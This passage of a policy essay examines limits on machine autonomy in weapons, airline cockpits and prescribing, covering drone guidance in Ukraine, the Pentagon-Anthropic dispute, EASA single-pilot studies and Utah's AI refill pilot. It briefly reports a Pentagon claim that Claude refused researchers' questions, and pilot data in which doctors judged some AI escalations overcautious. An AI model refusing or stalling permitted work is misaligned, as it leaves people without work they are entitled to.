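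She also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and marking out an area in which a weapon may attack anything that fits a description, provided the information is equally good. Much depends on that condition, because the person who marks out the area decides before the weapon finds anything, and a family may drive into the area an hour later. Her argument is therefore stronger for a ship on the open sea than for a target in a town.

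### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and a radio, and a pilot watches the video and steers them into the target. Both armies jam the radio link. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is software that completes the attack after the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The drone's computer then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

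Under the Pentagon's definitions, this drone is only semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, but artillery crews could never call off a shell after firing it either.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. Going from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from 6.7 to 1.3, so guidance would save money even if it cost almost four times as much as the drone. The real gain may be smaller, since people who build and fly drones have reasons to be optimistic about them, but it would have to be far smaller to remove the incentive to use guidance.

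Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, so jammers cannot block them and the pilot stays in control until impact. The spool adds weight, though, and the fibre can snag or break.

It is hard to know how many drones complete attacks by themselves. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in total. In 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits. Drones that also choose their own targets seem much rarer, though this is a rough impression and not a count. Activists say that armed forces have used some in conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

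### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that companies supplying AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. In a strategy memo that day, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

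Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that their mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary. His objection was therefore to the models' current unreliability, and a limit based on it would no longer apply once they became good enough. He defended the surveillance restriction on the grounds of democratic values instead.

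The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It also feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, the Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic was also worried about reliability, but it feared what the model might do without a person.

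The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one of the laws was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the second law covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. In November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

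Neither case depended on whether weapons should need human approval. But the dispute shows that a cap set by a supplier's contract is weak, since a customer who dislikes the terms can look for another supplier.

### New rules in Washington

In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reporters saw the unpublished document, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the military describes current systems as having a human in the loop and expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. It also writes that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is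 always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is about current systems, so it can be consistent with what the military expects of later ones.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The order makes it policy to revisit the rules on autonomy as AI becomes more capable, though a review could tighten them as well as loosen them. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

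Another memo places more of the *burden of proof* on those who refuse permission to use a system. In September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request for one must now sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo makes refusing a system harder than approving it, but does not change the rules for using these systems in operations. Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. He can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass the legislation, according to a planning memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

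The Senate committee that proposed the nuclear ban would also write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make it more specific. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. None of these rules would require a person to approve each attack, and the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not settle whether the Pentagon could still waive its review, so the Pentagon could potentially avoid the standards in an emergency.

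### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working out an international instrument, but did not commit to a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

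Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. The UN talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. Supporters argue that these weapons respond faster than people, reduce human error and keep soldiers out of danger. Critics doubt that software can tell a combatant from a civilian, and ask who would answer for a wrongful killing: the commander, the soldier who set up the mission or the company that wrote the program.

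The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could probably remain legal under these rules. Basing the limits on what a weapon attacks and how predictably it behaves seems more realistic than asking navies to give up defences they have used since 1980.

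### Why this limit moved when the nuclear one did not

A government with missile submarines can wait before retaliating, but a ship must decide whether to shoot down a missile before it hits. The need for speed explains why early defences were automated better than it explains why attack drones were, because a drone pilot's problem is usually losing the link to the drone, not reacting too slowly.

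Conventional weapons are also used repeatedly, which gives militaries a record of results that they don't have for nuclear launch. Navies can test their guns against target drones, and the armies in Ukraine launch thousands of drones a day, so a commander can compare guided drones with piloted ones within weeks.

A mistake with conventional weapons also does less damage than one with nuclear weapons. The Patriot errors of 2003 killed three airmen, and the Army investigated, changed its procedures and kept using the system. Nobody could count on being able to do the same after a mistaken nuclear launch. Leaders also give up less power, since a president who lets a gun fire automatically at incoming missiles still decides whether to go to war.

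Finally, whoever delegates first can gain an immediate advantage. If one army's drones get through jamming and the other's do not, the second army loses vehicles every day until it catches up. Automating nuclear retaliation would bring little such gain if the enemy already expected retaliation. The advantage of delegating first also makes a treaty harder to reach, because a government that gave up autonomous weapons would have to trust its rivals to do the same and could check their compliance no better than in the nuclear case.

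## Airline cockpits and the second pilot

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s might carry five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the end of the 1980s, new long-haul airliners needed only the two pilots. Airlines dropped the other jobs one at a time as equipment took over the work, so the airline cockpit fits the coupling claim well for much of its history.

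The radio operator sent and received Morse code, and left the cockpit once voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean from the stars and from radio signals. Inertial navigation automated this by measuring every acceleration since departure, and most airlines stopped carrying navigators around 1970.

The flight engineer lasted longer. This crew member sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. A US rule of 1948 required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and it soon certified two short-haul jets, the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, still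 wanted a third person in the cockpit. Its contract with United Airlines kept three crew members in the airline's 737s for more than a decade.

The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in 1980. The union threatened a national strike for March 1981. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80, and that two pilots could also safely fly the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, then in development. Boeing had already started building 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it converted them for two pilots.

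The task force had two advantages that nobody arguing about the second pilot has today. Two-pilot jets had been flying for about fifteen years, so the task force could compare their safety record with that of three-crew jets. It also concluded that the case for a third crew member had not been made, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep one.

### What the automation does now

On an ordinary flight, the pilots take off by hand and engage the autopilot soon afterwards. A flight management computer then guides the aircraft along the planned route, controls its climb and descent, and adjusts the engines. Some newer airliners can also automatically make an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure, or steer out of the way of another aircraft.

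In an automatic landing, the aircraft follows two radio beams from the airport, one marking the centre of the runway and the other the angle of descent. Near the ground, the autopilot uses height measurements from a radio altimeter to determine when to raise the nose. The pilots still choose the airport, set up the approach, check that the runway and weather are within limits, and break off the landing if something looks wrong. In good weather, they make most landings by hand.

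Some small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, or the system engages itself when it detects that nobody is responding. It then picks an airport, flies there, warns other aircraft by radio, lands and stops. The FAA first certified such a system, made by Garmin, in 2020. In December 2025 the system landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the plane lost cabin pressure. The operator said that both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system in control.

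The same technology would have to be much more reliable to replace an airliner's second pilot than to land a small aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious. Without it, everyone aboard the small aircraft would probably die, so a system that landed safely nine times out of ten would be a huge improvement. To justify removing a healthy second pilot from an airliner, a system would have to do about as well as that pilot.

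### Two ways to fly with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ways of reducing the crew. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could sleep while the other flew alone. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would handle the entire flight.

The cruise proposal would extend an existing practice. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would let the other pilot fly alone for about two and a half hours. Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting, and with this change two might be enough.

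From 2022 to 2025 EASA paid for a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the cruise proposal by listing the situations that a two-pilot crew has to handle, such as a fuel leak, a storm ahead or a sick passenger, and asking what would change in each if one pilot was asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

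*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one scenario a passenger became steadily more ill on a flight to Buenos Aires, and in the other two hydraulic systems failed on a different flight. Each time, the captain had left the cockpit to "rest" and the first officer had to decide when to call for help. The captain returned about two minutes after the call, but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes had passed, to allow for grogginess.

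The first officers all coped with the hydraulic failures and switched off the correct pumps. But three of them rated their mental workload between 8 and 10, which the researchers took to be at or near the limit, even though the autopilot kept working. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. In the medical scenario, one first officer chose to divert to a closed airport and realised his mistake while explaining the plan to the returning captain.

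A second pilot did not prevent every questionable decision. Three crews left out the engines' reverse thrust when they calculated how much runway they needed, which ruled out all the nearby airports. They flew on to London, about an hour further, despite a red message to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had overlooked reverse thrust or deliberately chosen a longer runway.

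The other experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, and the resting pilots really slept. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, had planned for ten crews but found only five in ten months of recruiting. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two crews had the full rest period. For the other three, news of an airport closure ended it after 67 minutes, and a simulated engine fire started three minutes later, when the resting pilot had just woken up.

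Crews with a newly woken pilot took the urgent steps against the fire about as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so the captain did both jobs. The two experiments are useful mainly for identifying what the second pilot does that the aircraft cannot yet do. They cannot show how often a lone pilot would get into trouble, because the samples are tiny and the A350 captains were awake during their "rest".

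### Incapacitation

The second pilot is most obviously useful when the first becomes ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US figures for the 1980s. Scheduled airline flights had 51 recorded cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all of them. Charter flying and similar work had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because investigators are more likely to hear about a lone pilot's illness if the aircraft crashes. Still, the 51 safe recoveries are good evidence that a second pilot changes outcomes.

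The "1% rule" in aviation medicine shows how much safety depends on this. It allows a pilot to fly in a two-pilot crew if the chance of sudden incapacitation is below 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The usual justification assumes that a tenth of flying time is critical, and that in those phases the other pilot fails to take over in one case in a hundred. The chance of an accident is then

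1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

With one pilot and no backup, every incapacitation would be fatal and the risk would be a thousand times higher. An automatic system would have to save the aircraft in 999 out of 1,000 cases to bring the risk back to its original level.

It must first notice that something is wrong. In a 1971 study, pilots pretended to be subtly unwell, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. A monitoring system could look for a lack of activity, but a healthy pilot may do nothing for long stretches of the cruise. Cameras can measure how often the pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light make them less reliable. The researchers doubted that pilots would accept heart or brain sensors. They also considered having cabin crew check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but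 a problem could go unnoticed for most of that time, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. They found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

Subtle incapacitation seems to be far more common than collapse. About 4,200 pilots answered the survey's questions on the subject, and on average they had noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flying hours. This is at best a rough estimate, because the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation" and respondents probably counted many colleagues who were tired.

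### Fatigue, waking up and other hazards

Four of the five captains flying alone in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start must have contributed, and the captains also had to go without coffee and sugar. There was no comparison crew with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. One captain suggested that by the end of a long period alone, the pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

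*Sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. A fixed recovery period works only if the pilot waits it out, and in at least one of the two A350 scenarios most of the returning captains started helping before their 15 minutes were over. A captain who is responsible for the aircraft will not easily sit and watch a junior colleague deal with a failure. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave no time to recover. At 35,000 feet, people can then act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

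Pilots also check each other's work constantly. One sets a heading or enters a route, and the other confirms it. A lone pilot can only recheck their own work, and whatever caused a mistake may also keep them from noticing it. Software could do some of this checking, such as confirming that a pilot is about to shut down the correct engine. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's checks in general.

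The last hazard is toilet breaks. Someone has to be strapped in at the controls at all times in case of turbulence. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, which is less than the two-and-a-half-hour rest period in the experiments. A lone pilot who cannot wait has to hand the controls to a colleague who may still be half asleep. Several of the A320 pilots thought this might be harder to solve than fatigue.

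### The conclusion of the European study

Rutten and colleagues concluded that it was not currently possible to show that the cruise proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. They did not conclude that it was dangerous. The uncertainty was partly due to the manufacturers, who said their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the handover but did not give the researchers details.

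Flying the whole way with one pilot would be harder still. A slow handover matters most near the ground, so the aircraft would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot was incapacitated, then complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues point out that the aircraft would effectively need to fly itself, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions in unforeseen situations. An operator on the ground could help, but this would need a secure and reliable link, and giving every flight its own operator would not reduce the number of staff needed.

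EASA accepted the conclusion and said that it applied to current cockpit designs. The agency now plans to concentrate on new technology for flights with two pilots. A "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew and reduces their workload might later make smaller crews possible, but those who want to remove a pilot must first show EASA that the technology benefits normal two-pilot flights.

### What Airbus, airlines and pilots want

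Airbus has promoted single-pilot cruising since at least 2021, when Reuters reported that the company was working with Cathay Pacific on a version of the A350 for this purpose. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus called the concept "an ambition for long haul flights" and promised systems to detect drowsiness, reduce workload and help with failures. EASA once thought such flights could begin in 2027.

Airlines have been more cautious in public. Cathay said in 2021 it had not committed to being the first customer, and Lufthansa, which had also worked on the idea, said it had no plans to use it. A long-haul flight with two pilots instead of three or four would cost less. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also extended the hours a two-pilot crew may work, and they found no sign of this. Without that change, an airline would pay for new equipment and training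 and still need the extra pilots.

Pilot unions oppose both proposals. In 2019 the Air Line Pilots Association published a paper on the dangers of single-pilot flying, and the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation have campaigned to keep two pilots at the controls at all times. It is reasonable to be suspicious of the unions' motives, because their members' jobs are at stake. However, Airbus has a commercial interest too, and the European study supported many of the unions' safety concerns.

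The pilots in the experiments also raised problems that a simulator cannot reproduce. First officers said they would hesitate to wake a captain over something that might turn out to be minor. Others feared that if airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights, interrupting a rest period could leave the crew without enough permitted working time to reach the destination. A pilot would then be under pressure not to call for help.

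The politics affected the research. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) records that EASA asked the project in 2023 to stop promoting its own website, and that the researchers avoided social media and public conferences. The closing event was supposed to be public, with at least 50 outside participants, but became a restricted online meeting of 28 people. Airbus, the airlines' association and the pilots' groups all sat on the panel the researchers consulted.

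### The Citation exemptions

Regulators do not require two pilots in every jet. American and European authorities have approved several small models for one pilot after testing their cockpits for single-pilot use. The FAA also granted exemptions for some older Cessna Citation business jets that it had originally certified for two pilots, allowing a pilot to fly them alone after special training and checks.

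On 28 September 2026 the FAA announced that it would issue no more of these exemptions and would withdraw the existing ones. The decision applies to Citations heavier than 12,500 pounds that met the same certification standards as airliners. According to the National Law Review (2026), the agency found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations when both were flown by one pilot.

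Both groups in the comparison had one pilot, so it does not show that one pilot is twice as dangerous as two. The difference may exist because a jet designed for two people is harder to fly alone, or it may come from the age of the aircraft, the training or the kind of flying. To measure the value of a second pilot, the FAA would need to compare the same models flown by one pilot and by two. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard in some of the accidents. The agency mentioned two fatal crashes in 2025, but investigators have not yet established the cause of either.

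The FAA's other reason was that people had broken the conditions of the exemptions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions did not allow, and falsified records of pilots' tests. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The FAA had allowed one person to do a job designed for two on the understanding that training would make up for it, but found it could not rely on the training. A future exemption for airliners would probably depend on similar promises about procedures and rest.

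### Why proof takes thirty million flights

If EASA allowed a trial of airliners with one pilot at the controls and nothing went wrong, how many flights would it take to show they were safe enough?

If the chance of an accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = 2.996, so the bound is about

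3/*n*.

After *n* flights without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is three in 1,000 after 1,000 flights. A reasonable target for a modern airliner is fewer than one accident in ten million flights. Showing that an airliner meets this target would take about 30 million flights without an accident.

| Accident rate to rule out | Accident-free flights needed | Time for 100 aircraft | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
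|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 41 years | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 411 years | 41 years |

The times assume that each aircraft makes two flights a day, which is a lot for a long-haul jet. One accident during the trial would raise the requirement to about 47 million flights, even if the accident was bad luck. A major change to the software could also restart the count, because the earlier flights tested a different system.

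These numbers do not depend on how good the system is, so a perfect system has to wait as long as any other. After a million flights, a perfect system will certainly have a clean record, one that exactly meets the target has a 90% chance of a clean record, and one ten times worse than the target still has a 37% chance. A regulator looking at a clean record would therefore have difficulty telling the three systems apart. The flights are also supposed to provide the evidence for relaxing the rule, but they cannot begin until someone relaxes it.

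The same arithmetic applies to the other side. It would take tens of millions of flights with one pilot to show from accident records that one pilot is slightly more dangerous than two. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In 1981 that burden fell on the people who wanted to keep a third crew member, and they lost, but it now falls on those who want to remove the second pilot.

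This argument has a limit, because regulators can approve a new airliner without first observing 30 million flights. They test each part of the aircraft and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures should occur. In the 1980s they let twin-engined jets fly further from the nearest airport after examining engine failures in service, which were common enough to count. Regulators could assess a system that detects incapacitation in similar ways. Researchers could test it with hundreds of pilots in simulators and count its false alarms on normal two-pilot flights. It would be much harder to test a replacement for the colleague who listens to a plan and makes the other pilot realise that the airport is closed, because nobody can list all the mistakes that such a colleague might catch.

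### A lasting cap or a capability lag?

The case for a capability lag is currently strong. Automatic systems can land a plane in fog, but they have not matched the second pilot at spotting an ill colleague or catching a wrong decision. EASA ties its conclusion to current cockpit designs and expects to reconsider it. On the tests used here, the second pilot clearly passes on authority and effect, but the field fails on capability. The sixty years in which airliners have had both automatic landing and two pilots are therefore much weaker evidence against the coupling claim than they seem.

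But the removal of the flight engineer is a poor guide to how this lag would end. The engineer's work was mostly routine, so manufacturers could list the tasks, automate them and watch the result on every flight. The second pilot is valuable mostly in rare events, which leave little to measure. Removing the engineer also left two pilots who could check and replace each other, while removing one of those pilots would leave no one to check or replace the other. And people who wanted to remove the engineer could cite years of flights by two-pilot jets. The closest equivalent today is the record of small single-pilot jets, which regulators hold to a lower standard partly because they carry fewer people.

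The two-pilot rule could therefore outlast the lag, perhaps by decades. If monitoring and checking systems matched a human colleague for years on two-pilot flights and regulators still required the colleague, the rule would be a counterexample to the coupling claim. The cruise proposal will probably be the first test, because pilots usually have more time to recover from a mistake at altitude and the second pilot is only a few steps away.

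## Medical prescribing

American law allows only a licensed person to prescribe medicine, even if a computer might choose the drug better. For decades this rule looked at least as firm as the two-pilot rule, but in October 2025 Utah officials agreed to stop enforcing the state's version against one company. Within a year they had offered similar terms to several others.

### Who may prescribe

Since 1951, federal law has required a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law" before a pharmacist may dispense a drug that is unsafe to take without supervision. Congress let the states decide who gets a licence. For controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, the prescriber also needs a federal registration.

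Licensing makes a doctor responsible for each prescription. If a doctor prescribes carelessly, the state can take away the licence, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. A program has no licence for the state to take away. Software already warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and some insulin pumps adjust doses by themselves, but a doctor decides whether to prescribe the pump.

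As worded, the federal rule applies regardless of how well a machine performs, so it fits the definition of a cap. But lawmakers in 1951 had no prescribing programs to assess, so they could not have based the rule on evidence that people prescribe better than machines.

### MYCIN

In 1972, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford began developing MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before a laboratory has identified the bacterium, so they choose drugs that work against the likely ones.

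The program held several hundred if-then rules that its developers had written with specialists. One rule was that if a bacterium is round, grows in chains and turns purple in a standard staining test, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. It looked for rules that could settle the question, then for the facts those rules needed, and asked the doctor for any fact it could not work out. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, it combined them as

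*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

The program combined certainties of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, into 0.82. It then looked for the smallest set of drugs that would cover every likely bacterium, taking account of allergies and kidney function. A doctor could make it display the rule behind a question it had asked.

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a comparison of treatment plans for ten meningitis cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Each case had ten plans: one from the computer program MYCIN, five from Stanford infectious-disease faculty, one each from a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the plans without knowing which came from the program. The specialists found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65% of ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members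 and 30% for the student. MYCIN did not miss any treatable bacteria.

MYCIN and the best faculty member differed by only two ratings out of the 80 each received. This suggests that MYCIN matched the specialists on ten cases of one disease. The outside specialists rejected more than a third of even the best faculty member's plans, which shows how much specialists disagree.

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Because patient records were on paper, a doctor had to use a terminal connected to a shared research computer and type in answers for half an hour or so. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, and someone would have had to keep its rules up to date. People also worried about who would be responsible for bad advice, but the practical problems were probably enough to keep it out. MYCIN matched specialists at choosing a drug, but only after someone else had examined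 the patient and entered the facts. Its absence from hospitals is therefore better explained by what it couldn't yet do than by a deliberate limit on its role.

### More people gained the right to prescribe

The right to prescribe spread to other professions but not to computers. By the mid-2000s nurse practitioners could prescribe in every state, though some states still required a doctor's supervision. Utah has also extended prescribing to physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, has long campaigned against such extensions without stopping them, so doctors' interests alone can't have kept computers from prescribing.

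Some of these powers require very little information about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacist in the state can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. It adds that in ordinary clinics a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests, though it acknowledges that national data on this are limited. If that is right, control over routine renewals was already partly nominal before AI was involved.

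### How Utah set its law aside

Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the boundaries between what different professions may do.

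Doctronic, a company that offers a free AI health assistant and $39 video visits with doctors, applied to use its AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. The state left the AI unlicensed, but its licensing division promised to take no action against Doctronic for "unlawful conduct", which covers practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

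A second promise protects clinicians. Each renewal can carry the name of a licensed prescriber who has had no contact with the patient, and the division will not pursue that person for unprofessional conduct merely for being named. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the state as waiving its unprofessional-conduct laws for the developer, but the signed text is more specific. In the later stages of the pilot, the named prescriber may not have seen the case before the pharmacy receives the prescription, in which case the state would have agreed in writing to nominal human control.

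The permitted list has about 190 common drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

### The steps of a renewal

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills. She creates an account, verifies her identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks that the name on the label is hers and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

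Next the AI asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether she has had side effects, what else she takes, and whether her health or allergies have changed. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests required for the drug. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

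A patient's usual doctor may never hear about a prescription renewed through Doctronic. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal does appear in the Surescripts record.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
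| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10%, afterwards |

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, but some accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more human review.

The move to phase two is the important one because doctors no longer check prescriptions before patients receive the pills. By the time a doctor finds a mistake, the patient may already be taking them, so the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient.

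The phases are also small. By the same arithmetic that applies to accident-free flights, if 250 patients had no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases had a serious injury, the bound would be 0.24%. Ruling out a rate of one serious injury in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, but a refill service could reach that number much sooner than an airline could complete 30 million flights. Noticing the injuries is harder. Doctronic has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who spends a year on the wrong dose may never connect the harm to a refill.

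### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the higher figure of 97% that has also circulated. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors was satisfied with 97% of all recommended renewals.

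Press reports also cite a figure of 99.2%, which comes from an earlier comparison by Doctronic's founders and colleagues, not from the pilot. In 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits.

Out of every 100 requests in the pilot, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
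|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor was satisfied | 2 |
| Escalated | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

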